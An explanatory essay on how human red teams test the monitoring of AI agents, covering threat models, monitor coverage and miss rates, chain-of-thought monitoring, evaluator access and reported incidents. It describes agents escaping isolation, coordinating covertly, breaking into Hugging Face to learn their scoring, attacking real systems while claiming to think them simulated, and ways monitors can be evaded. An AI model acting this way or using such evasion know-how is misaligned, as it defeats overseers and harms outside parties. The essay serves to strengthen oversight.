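# What human red teams have found against the monitoring of AI agents, and what it means for design

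## How AI agents are monitored and why people test the monitoring

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as writing code or running commands. AI companies use agents in much of their own work. Monitors, which are often AI models themselves, review the agents' actions and flag suspicious ones. To test the monitors, a company can bring in a red team, a group of people who act as an adversary and look for ways to get past a defence. In this case the adversary is the agent, so a person takes the agent's place, with the same task and permissions, and tries to do something harmful without being flagged.

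For example, an engineer might ask an agent to fix a company's payment system that sometimes charges customers twice when the connection drops. The agent can read and change the source code, run tests, query the database and submit the fix. It might take 400 actions over an afternoon, nearly all of them routine. The same permissions would also let it copy customer records to an outside server or delete the transaction log.

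### Why plan for an agent that works against its operator

Agents have a great deal of access. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, in April for research, model training and security work, on tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days. Anthropic concluded that the model had the opportunity to perform most of the harmful actions on the company's list, and that limits on permissions alone could not rule any of them out.

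An agent can do damage without being hostile. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article about the automatic checks in the company's coding agent, lists four causes of dangerous actions. If the fix seemed to need a database password, an overeager payment agent could use one it happened to find. The agent could also make an honest mistake and delete a live table that it took for a test copy. Someone could redirect it by planting instructions in the bug report, which engineers call prompt injection. Or the agent could be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice.

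Events in the summer of 2026 complicated that picture. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models under evaluation gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times on several models with internet access enabled. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that ten of those runs led to 19 actions against real targets, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. Anthropic's preliminary diagnosis is that the models convinced themselves that the targets were simulated, and that they were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic also blames the set-up of its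 own three incidents, in which the prompt stated that the models had no internet access.

That is reckless, but it falls short of a hidden plan. Anthropic nevertheless raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in August, though it said its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. Agents went further in staged scenarios that Lynch, Hughes and colleagues described in July 2026. They covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud, and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. These scenarios show that a model can behave this way, but not how often it would.

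It therefore makes sense to plan against a hostile agent even if nobody has caught one. An operator who sees a suspicious command often cannot tell which of the four causes produced it, and the first response to all four is to stop the command. Assuming hostility also leads designers to consider what happens if the agent avoids the places the monitor covers, which they can overlook under milder assumptions. But designers who assume hostility can overlook overeager actions, which Anthropic's engineers found tricky to catch because they resemble ordinary problem-solving and involve no hostile reasoning.

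A threat model puts the assumption in writing by stating what the adversary wants, knows and can do. For the payment agent, the threat model might be that the agent wants to get customer records out of the company unnoticed, that it knows the code and knows a monitor exists but has not seen the monitor's instructions, and that it can do whatever its permissions allow. Changing any part of this changes the test. For example, an agent that has read the monitor's instructions is much more dangerous, even with the same permissions. Anthropic's own threat model concerns larger stakes. The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists the eight pathways to catastrophe in the August report, including backdoors in code, poisoned training data for later models, and a model copying itself to outside computers. The April version had six pathways, and the August report added sabotage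 inside other AI developers and inside major governments.

### The path of one action

Suppose the payment agent is trying to reproduce the double charge with real data and proposes a command that would export last week's transactions to a public file-sharing site.

Fixed rules first decide whether the monitor needs to check the command. In Claude Code's auto mode, read-only tools run without a check, and so do edits to files inside the project, since people can review those later through version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the monitor, so the export does too.

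The monitor then compares the action with what the engineer asked for. In the simplest design, it outputs a score, say from 0 to 100, for how suspicious the action looks. The export might score 85, because the engineer asked for a bug fix and said nothing about sharing customer data, and the destination is public. Anthropic removes the agent's own commentary from what the monitor reads, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision.

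A threshold turns the score into a decision. The company could let actions that score below 40 run, send those from 40 to 80 to a person, and block anything higher. Auto mode produces a yes or no instead of a number, but it still has a threshold, which is an instruction to its first filter to err on the side of blocking. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. Auto mode brings in the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The check that Anthropic built for its test environments after the July incidents is stricter. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

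People asked to approve every action may miss dangerous commands that an automated check would block. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in a mock environment, with one plainly dangerous command slipped into the permission prompts of each session. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. People may well guard their own code better than a mock project, and Anthropic was making the case for a change to its product. But the testers' catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect when people approve prompts over and over. In real use, people approve 97% of these prompts.

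Much monitoring happens only after the agent has acted, and the industry calls this offline monitoring. In the routine that GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes, a monitor reads the transcript of what an agent did and flags suspicious activity, then a human reviewer judges whether it is concerning and decides how to respond. At Anthropic in April, filters reduced the number of flags and researchers read about 50 transcripts a week. If the payment agent's export had gone through, a reviewer might have seen it the next day. The company would then have taken the file down, changed any exposed passwords and searched for similar actions. A company can restore a deleted table from a backup, but it can't take back customer records that a stranger has already downloaded, so if it relies on offline review, it needs to block irreversible actions beforehand.

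Anthropic also argues that an agent inclined to do harm will probably try more than once, which gives reviewers more than one chance to catch it. Suppose the agent has *n* good opportunities and attacks at each one independently with probability *p*. Exactly one attack is most likely when *p* = 1/*n*, and even then its probability is only (1 − 1/*n*)^(*n*−1), which falls towards 1/e, about 37%, as *n* grows. For large *n*, the agent never attacks in about another 37% of cases and attacks at least twice in about 26%. This weakens the argument, because about 58% of the agents that do attack at this rate attack just once. Anthropic adds that a real model is unlikely to tune its rate so finely, which makes a single attack less probable than the formula gives.

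A control protocol is the set of rules for what an agent may do, what the company reviews and what happens after an alarm. Its designers intend it to work even if the agent is hostile. The monitor is usually an AI model too, so it might cooperate with the agent it watches. One way to reduce this risk is to use a trusted monitor, a weaker model that its operators think is unlikely to work against them. Anthropic, for instance, had the older Claude Opus 4.6 monitor Mythos Preview.

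### Coverage, misses and false alarms

Three rates describe how well the monitoring works. Coverage is the share of agent activity that reaches a monitor. If 300 of the payment agent's 400 actions reach the monitor, coverage is 75%. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions reaching the monitor that it fails to flag. If 5 of the 300 are harmful and the monitor flags 4 of them, the miss rate is 20%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. If it flags 3 of the other 295, the false alarm rate is about 1%.

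The miss rate excludes actions the monitor never saw. If harmful actions are spread evenly across the agent's work, the chance that the monitor flags any given one is 0.75 × 0.80, or 60%, rather than the 80% implied by the miss rate alone. An adaptive attacker, meaning an agent that chooses its actions based on what it knows about the defence, would not spread them evenly. It would do its harm among the 100 unseen actions, and the chance of flagging a harmful action would fall from 60% towards zero.

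The commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a case of harm at Anthropic that monitoring didn't cover. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. People noticed because the jobs were gone. Even an excellent monitor would have made no difference, because nobody was logging the employee's AI use. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm that.

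There is a trade-off between misses and false alarms. Auto mode's first filter, which leans towards blocking, stopped 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, or about 850. A second, slower check of those flags cut the figure to 0.4%, or about 40, but raised the miss rate on a set of real overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%. The right balance depends partly on how many alarms people have time to check.

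The 17% comes from 52 actions. Anthropic explains that the set is small because each entry needs an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and a person to capture and label it. There are hardly any recorded cases of deliberate sabotage from real use, so a company that wants to know its miss rate against a hostile agent has to create the hostile actions. GovAI reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI do this by building transcripts of the harm a misaligned agent might attempt and checking whether their monitors flag them.

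### Red teams, and what is different about this kind

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red team" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computing in the 1980s, with teams that attacked classified systems to assess their security. In June 1997 one of its teams took part in a military exercise called Eligible Receiver. The team gained full control of machines on more than 36 government networks, using software that anyone could get from the internet and no inside information. Red teams in computer security usually attack unannounced, because defenders who expect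 a test prepare for it, and the defenders treat the attack as a real intrusion.

In AI, the term now usually has a narrower meaning. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in 2025 that many people understand an AI red team as testers who try to "break" a model by getting it to produce unwanted outputs. The testers learn what the model is not supposed to do, then try different prompts until it does it. If the payment company ran a customer-service chatbot, such a team might try to make it explain how to commit card fraud. The tester plays a malicious user attacking the model, and after a successful attack the developers usually revisit the model's training or filters.

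In a test of agent monitoring, the tester plays the AI and targets the system around it. The tester is given the double-charge bug to fix, the agent's permissions and a secret aim, such as getting customer records out. The tester succeeds by causing harm that nobody catches in time, and the fix may be wider coverage, narrower permissions, a better monitor or a faster response. The model's own good behavior doesn't count, because the test assumes it has already failed. Even if an agent would refuse every harmful request from a user, that doesn't show what the company would notice if it stopped refusing. Majumdar and colleagues complain that most AI red teaming concentrates on flaws in single models and neglects the systems and people around them. Tests of monitoring partly address this, but they usually begin with a system that already exists, and Majumdar and colleagues want the questioning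 to start before anyone builds it.

Human adversaries find weaknesses that ready-made attacks miss. In April, Anthropic's monitor flagged 97% of the attempts in one standard collection of simulated sabotage. A staff member of METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, had already spent three weeks in February and March working against the same monitoring. The monitor flagged roughly none of the attacks that used the best strategy from that exercise. Both results are sound, but the first measures how the monitor does against typical sabotage and the second how it does against someone who has studied it. Anthropic thought its model unlikely to find and exploit such weaknesses without being told of them, but acknowledged that its defences depend to a significant extent on obscurity.

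For that reason, the sections below name the kinds of attack without describing how people carried them out. Anthropic likewise left the details of its known weaknesses out of the public version of its report, to keep them out of web searches and the training data of future models.

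## Deciding which AI behaviour the human tester stands in for

Whether a red team "beat" the monitoring depends on which AI behaviour the company asked it to imitate. A tester with three weeks to plan stands in for a much more dangerous agent than a tester with one afternoon. If nobody writes down the intended behaviour before the test, the company can dismiss a successful attack as unrealistic, and there is no agreed way to settle the argument.

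### What the threat model has to fix

The threat model for such a test needs to specify the harmful outcome, the agent's permissions, its knowledge of the monitoring, its skill, and the number of attempts it gets.

The outcome should be specific enough that two people would agree on whether it happened. "Undermine safety research" is too vague. "Change one safety evaluation so that it passes a model that should fail, and keep the change in place for five working days" is better, partly because it gives the defenders a deadline. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Landmark new METR report* describes METR's exercise at Anthropic, in which the tester had to imagine being an evil Claude and work out how to launch a rogue deployment without getting caught. A rogue deployment is a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. A full threat model would also specify how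 many agents run and for how long, since two agents running for an hour are a much smaller problem than a thousand running for a month.

The tester should work from an account with an agent's permissions. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access close to an employee's, can ask a colleague how the alerts work, which an agent can't do. If the tester records what access each step of an attack used, the company can discount any step that no agent could have taken.

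This entry should also state how closely people supervise the agent, because an agent could have the same permissions under heavy review or very little oversight. In the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged serious sabotage very unlikely if models were unreliable at complex technical work and people were heavily involved in reviewing it, but judged sabotage highly plausible if models routinely did significant technical work with very little oversight.

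A workable rule is that the tester may know whatever an agent with those permissions could look up. If the agent works in a code repository that also holds the monitor's instructions, the tester gets the instructions. If agents can't read the instructions, the tester gets them only in a second round. If, for example, 2 of 20 attacks succeed in the first round and 14 of 20 in the second, the company knows that its defence depends mostly on keeping the instructions secret, and it should find out which people and systems can read them.

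A tester's skill level is hard to adjust, because a security expert can't unlearn what they know. Evaluation designers can at least specify in the threat model which parts of the work the tester does personally and which they hand to an AI agent.

The number of attempts changes the result more than people tend to expect. Suppose each new idea for an attack has a one in ten chance of going unflagged. A tester who tries 20 independent ideas has a probability of 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, of finding at least one that works. Against the same monitor, a real agent that the company shuts down at the first flag has only a 10% chance of succeeding with its first idea. The threat model therefore has to specify what happens to the agent after a flag, and whether it could practise beforehand somewhere the company doesn't look. If it could, 88% is the more realistic figure.

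### The eight pathways, and how much of each a person can act out

The eight pathways in the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) are a good place to start when choosing the harmful outcome. Anthropic listed the same eight in February, but used "sabotage" in some places where it now uses "undermining". The first column of the table lists these pathways, and the rest of the table, which is not Anthropic's, covers what one person could do in about three weeks.

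| Pathway | What a tester could do | What the test would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging: deliberately doing slightly worse safety research across many tasks | Very little | Months of mediocre work by many agents |
| Targeted undermining of safety research | Falsify one experiment or evaluation | The decisions people would later base on it |
| Code backdoors to help future misaligned models | Submit a harmless stand-in for a backdoor and see who notices | The later model that would use it |
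| Poisoning the training data of future models | Add harmless marked examples to a dataset | The training run that would show whether they had any effect |
| Self-exfiltration: a model copying itself to outside computers and operating there | Try to move a dummy file of the same size out of the company | Surviving and operating outside |
| Persistent rogue internal deployment | Start a few agents without permission | Keeping them running while people search for them |
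| Undermining research at other AI developers | Nothing without the other company's consent | The other company's systems and staff |
| Undermining decisions in major governments | At most a staged exercise with an agency's consent | Real officials making real decisions |

A human tester can act out the first stage of five pathways: targeted undermining, backdoors, data poisoning, self-exfiltration and rogue deployment. In each, that stage is a short series of actions that either succeeds or fails. The later stages would take months or require a future model, so a three-week test has to assume they would follow.

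Diffuse sandbagging is also a poor fit for a human tester, because no single action in it is harmful enough to flag and one person can't produce enough bad work to matter. A company could mix deliberately weakened research into its normal output and ask reviewers to find it, but this would mostly test the reviewers rather than the monitor.

Outside testing is most useful for the opening moves, which is some comfort. Anthropic's (2025) assessment of Claude Opus 4 found strong reassurance against harms that would need long, highly reliable work while evading detection, and less against harms from one-off actions. METR drew a similar distinction for early 2026. Its Frontier Risk Report, summarised in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start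 a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

But METR also expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. As agents get better at sustained work, the right-hand column of the table matters more, and a test of opening moves covers less of the risk.

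The list could be incomplete. Anthropic's August argument includes the claim that its threat modelling is sufficient, and few people outside the company can check this. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. A company that doesn't develop AI models needs its own list anyway. For the payments company, copying customer records and deleting the transaction log would rank well above poisoning a future model's training data.

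### Where a person and a model differ

Human testers are more capable than current models as hostile agents in some ways and less capable in others, so we can't assume a model would succeed as often as a tester does.

The most important difference between a human tester and a model is that the tester can plan an attack where no monitor sees it, whether in their head, on paper or in conversation with a friend. A model working on a hard problem usually writes out its reasoning first, in what developers call a chain of thought, and the company can have a monitor read it.

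AI agents, though, have the advantage in speed and numbers. A human tester works about 120 hours in three weeks. A hundred copies of an agent can do 120 hours of work in 72 minutes, even if each works no faster than a person. They also don't get bored of trying variations of the same idea. But copies of one model are likely to come up with similar attacks, so a hundred of them may try far fewer than a hundred different ones.

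Human testers and AI agents also differ in skill. METR's evidence for early 2026 included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Where progress was easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did significantly worse when a challenge required strategic judgment, stealth or predicting what an adversary knows and will do. Good security testers are strong in those areas, so a human test at the time probably overstated how well a model could hide and understated how much it could build.

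Models have improved a lot since early 2026, and METR's finding may already be out of date. In August, Anthropic acknowledged as limitations of its argument that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believed, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. To account for this, a company could run the attack twice, first with the tester planning and an AI agent doing the technical work, then with the agent doing both. If the attack works only when a person plans it, the company is relying on models remaining poor planners. That may be acceptable for now, but the company should repeat the second run with every new model.

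Human testers also remember what they did the day before. The February threat model allowed for models that persistently pursue dangerous goals, models that do so only in some situations, and models that make innocent mistakes when the stakes are high. A tester who spends three weeks on one aim stands in for the persistent model. A model that turns hostile only occasionally might have a single session to work with and no preparation, unless it can leave notes for later sessions. A company worried about that kind of agent could give several testers two hours each without telling them the goal in advance, and would probably see cruder attacks.

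### Would monitored notes have given the tester away?

The METR researcher got past Anthropic's monitors with modest effort, but METR still inferred that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool monitors. It argued that monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

The idea behind this is sound. Planning comes before the attack, so a monitor that reads the plans can flag them while it is still working. The more an attacker has to write, the more chances the monitor has. Suppose an attack takes 40 pages of incriminating notes and the monitor has a 10% chance of flagging each page, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 pages get through is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%, so even a monitor this weak would very likely flag at least one.

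Changing either input changes the answer substantially. If the model writes so discreetly that the monitor flags only 1% of pages, all 40 get through about 67% of the time. If the monitor is as good as before but the model needs only three pages, all three get through about 73% of the time. METR's inference therefore depends on models having to write a lot and on that writing being easy enough for the monitor to flag.

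METR has decent evidence that models had to write out much of their reasoning. It obtained information about how the companies built their models, and concluded that none of the most capable ones could do long step-by-step reasoning without writing it down. It also measured performance without written reasoning on four benchmarks. But this evidence is about working out a plan from scratch. A model that had seen a workable plan in its training data, or found one in a company document, would have much less to work out.

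The evidence that a model's written reasoning would reveal its bad behaviour is weaker. The companies told METR that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible, which matters because a model trained to produce good-looking reasoning could learn to write one thing and do another. METR also ran experiments on how misleading the reasoning can be. But an incident at Anthropic this summer casts doubt on this evidence. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems. Anthropic found that the environment contained clear evidence that it was not a simulation, and that the model's actions were consistent with knowing this. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make this clearer, the model still took offensive actions.

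The model may have reasoned its way into a convenient belief, as Anthropic's preliminary diagnosis suggests, rather than hidden a plan. Its actions were visible to any monitor, but a monitor that took the reasoning at face value would have concluded that those actions had no real consequences.

METR's inference also holds only if the monitor reads the agent's reasoning, and some monitors are deliberately designed not to. The monitor in Claude Code's auto mode, for example, never sees the agent's commentary and might well miss a plan written out in full. A company that monitors only actions therefore can't count on detecting a plan because the agent wrote it down. It can have both protections by running two monitors, one that sees only actions and one that also sees the reasoning.

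Finally, the researcher wrote freely because nobody was reading. Someone who knew that a monitor would read the notes would have written fewer and kept the rest private. The main uncertainty is whether a model could do the same, which a human test can't show. The direct way to find out is to give a model the tester's goal in a sealed copy of the company's systems, let monitors read everything it writes, and see whether it makes progress before they flag it. If it succeeded without being flagged, the inference would fail for that model. The inference would also be in doubt if models became able to plan such attacks with their written reasoning switched off.

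### What one or two testers leave out

METR sent one person to Anthropic. In October 2026, it listed a second exercise in its *Updates*. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. An incident at OpenAI three months earlier had involved more participants than either exercise.

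In July, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack.

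Reading those messages at one a minute, eight hours a day, would take a person about 146 working days. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

The agents also organised themselves. In nine of 30 runs that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, the agent had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Together the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks. A lone tester has nobody else to take such risks, and knows the whole plan. When hundreds of agents work together, any one agent's transcript may contain only a small part of the plan.

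Yet a large group of agents is also harder to hide. If a monitor had even a 1% chance of flagging each of 700 agents independently, the chance of it flagging none would be 0.99^700, or less than one in a thousand. With so many agents, how people respond to an alarm matters more than whether one goes off.

OpenAI reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, during an earlier run of the same evaluation. Responders traced the alert to the agents, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A second alert on 5 July led the company to take a compromised internal system offline, but the detection and response staff did not understand the significance of the agents' communication. Testing resumed on 7 July. The new activity started the next day, and the break-in at Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July.

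Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company found the intrusion using AI-assisted detection and reconstructed it from more than 17,000 recorded events, but did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July, from agents' activity against its own systems that was not part of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI made the connection to the break-in on 20 July, nine days after it began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the earlier alerts as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

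OpenAI says the system-level safeguards in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. It had left them out of these tests to measure the models' full abilities. If OpenAI is right, we can learn little from the incident about how often those safeguards miss an attack. We can still learn about monitoring coverage and about the response to an alarm whose meaning isn't yet clear.

It also exposes a gap in how companies choose what to test. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring their tests. That doesn't fit well under any of Anthropic's eight pathways, so a red team that followed the list strictly might never have tried it. A threat model should include agents that do serious damage for the sake of a trivial goal.

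A small team can make up for some of this by directing a few dozen agents in a sealed environment, with permission to let them share what they find. That would reproduce the division of labour, though not the full scale. Testing the response takes even fewer people, since one tester could recreate an ambiguous alert like the one on 27 June, send it to whoever is on call at the weekend, and see whether they stop the run.

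## Access, independence and the right to publish

Before an outside test of monitoring starts, the company and the tester have to agree on how much the tester can learn and how much of that the tester can share. If they wait until after an embarrassing finding, both sides will negotiate with that finding in mind. The table lists six terms and what readers of the final report lose if the company gets its way on each.

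| Term to settle | The company's preferred answer | What a reader can no longer infer |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester may see | Only the systems and documents the company picks | That the rest works as well as the part the tester saw |
| How long the tester has | A few days | That a weakness nobody found isn't there |
| Who pays | The company, with more work to come if it is satisfied | That mild wording means mild findings |
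| Who may redact | The company, without marking the gaps | That the published evidence is a fair sample of what the tester relied on |
| Who may veto publication | The company | That the published reports are typical of the tests that took place |
| Whether the company can withdraw silently | Yes, at any point | That every company that started is in the report |

### What the tester sees, and for how long

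*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into the model itself, information about it, and time. With black-box access, a tester can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access gives a full view and lets the tester retrain the model.

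The same division applies to tests of monitoring. A tester with black-box access would play the agent and see only whether anyone reacts. Grey-box access might add the log of alerts. White-box access might also include the monitor's instructions, its score for every action and a list of the activity it never receives. If nobody reacts to an attack, a black-box tester can't tell whether the monitor missed it, never received it, or raised an alarm that a reviewer dismissed, and so can't tell what needs repair.

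Outside evaluators tend to get days rather than weeks to test a model, according to Charnock and colleagues. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If testers find a certain weakness at a constant rate, on average once in ten working days, a four-day test has a probability of 1 − e^(−4/10), or about 33%, of finding it, so about two in three such tests would miss it. A 15-day test would have a probability of about 78% of finding it.

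Limits on a red team's scope are easier to overlook than limits on its time. According to METR, the three-week exercise at Anthropic covered only a subset of the company's internal monitoring and security systems, so its results don't show how the others would have performed.

Companies have reasons to withhold information from testers. A tester who knows a monitor's blind spots could leak them, and one who works for several developers could unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public-facing systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

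Other industries have found ways to manage the security risk of giving testers access. Charnock and colleagues list temporary accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what the role needs, logs of every file opened, and reading rooms on the company's premises. METR (2026) sorts its information into six confidentiality levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Such measures take staff time, but once they are in place, security is a weak reason to deny a tester access to the alert log.

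The timing of a test matters as well as its length. Companies have usually tested models shortly before release, by which time their own staff may have been using them for weeks. Apollo argued in 2025 that companies would use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else had access, with hardly any outside oversight. In January of that year, METR similarly argued that pre-deployment testing was not an adequate way to manage the risk. A test at release can't undo what the model has already done to the company's code or to the training data of its successor. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, happened during OpenAI's internal testing.

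Apollo and METR both evaluate models for AI companies, so both would benefit from an ongoing role inside those companies, and METR now has one at Anthropic. That is a reason to check their argument, and it seems right to check it against the record of internal incidents, which supports it.

### From reading a report to working inside the company

The earliest of these arrangements was a review of an argument, not a test. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared its unredacted report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, a draft critique by its own stress-testing team, and sample data from earlier assessments. METR also interviewed key employees. Its questions included how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

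METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions behind METR's assessment. METR published the list but was unable to publish the answers, so readers have to trust METR about them. METR itself had to take Anthropic's word for many of the answers.

Anthropic handled the redactions better. It marked each cut where it occurred in its public report and asked METR to comment publicly on the scope of the cuts, the reasons for them, whether they fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any of them mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. METR found the cuts small and reasonable. Anthropic also followed METR's recommendation to summarise some of the redacted evidence on how far Opus 4 differed from earlier models.

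METR's final review made the original report look a little better than it was, though this wasn't METR's fault. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed three and nine. Anthropic had fixed some of the problems in between, as a review is meant to encourage, but readers who see only the published version don't learn how good the company's argument was before an outsider looked at it.

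METR dealt with this in March 2026 by publishing two reviews of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the version it received in February and one of the revised version from 3 March. It advised readers to start with the review of the February version (METR, 2026). Anyone commissioning a test can do the same with little effort by asking the tester to publish the findings as they stood before the company responded and to list the fixes separately.

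#### The four-company pilot

The pilot that METR ran in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI involved greater access. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its models' raw chains of thought and to private information about how it used and monitored AI. The companies could decide which of their private information METR disclosed, but they could not veto the report. METR showed them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. Under some earlier agreements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish.

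Any company could leave silently until it had approved private information for inclusion. All four named companies stayed, but a reader can't tell from the list whether any others started and left.

Suppose ten companies join such an exercise and three have serious problems. If two of those three withdraw and the public never learns of it, the public sees eight companies, one with a serious problem. The apparent rate is 12.5% instead of 30%, even if every sentence in the report is true.

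METR says it noted redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting detail was removed without a note. It also says it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, partly because it relies on good relationships with the companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. An evaluator without such relationships might have made the same choices for the sake of accuracy, so outsiders cannot tell whether METR was protecting accuracy or its relationships.

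The silent exit is defensible for a first attempt. METR was asking four competitors to open their systems under a process with no template, and a way out may have made it easier for them to agree. In a repeat, METR could easily fix this by announcing the participants on the first day, so that people would notice if a company left.

#### Evaluators with a desk in the building

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Anthropic then published *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) on 18 September. The consulting firm Accenture is to red-team models, assess their alignment and test safeguards. Anthropic wrote that embedded evaluators could follow a model through training, speak directly to staff and report incidents. It also acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what they should see or how they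 should report.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work with employee-like access and would publish its results. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six people have company equipment and workspace, and access to internal tools similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories agreed beforehand, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of them.

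Boero (2026) reported this in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, under a headline saying that the company could not silence its evaluators. The evaluators were much freer to publish their verdicts than their evidence. On 5 November the team published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

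METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. It disclosed both, and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is far better than leaving out evidence without telling readers. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts would want to interpret such evidence for themselves.

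A public version can mislead slightly without containing anything false. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic published in August with what METR read in private. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

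Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) for publishing the evidence itself. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Evaluators of AI risk rely much more on judgment than financial auditors, who check accounts against shared standards, so a verdict without the evidence is less useful. Anthropic replies, in effect, that some of the evidence would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

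In a test of monitoring, the tester and the company can both get much of what they want. The tester can publish the number of attempts, the hours spent, the share of attempts the monitor flagged and how long people took to respond, without describing any attack. A company that redacts these figures too is doing so for some reason other than protecting its defences.

### Should the company pay for its own test?

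Anthropic pays Accenture directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. Anthropic wrote that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". It and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work.

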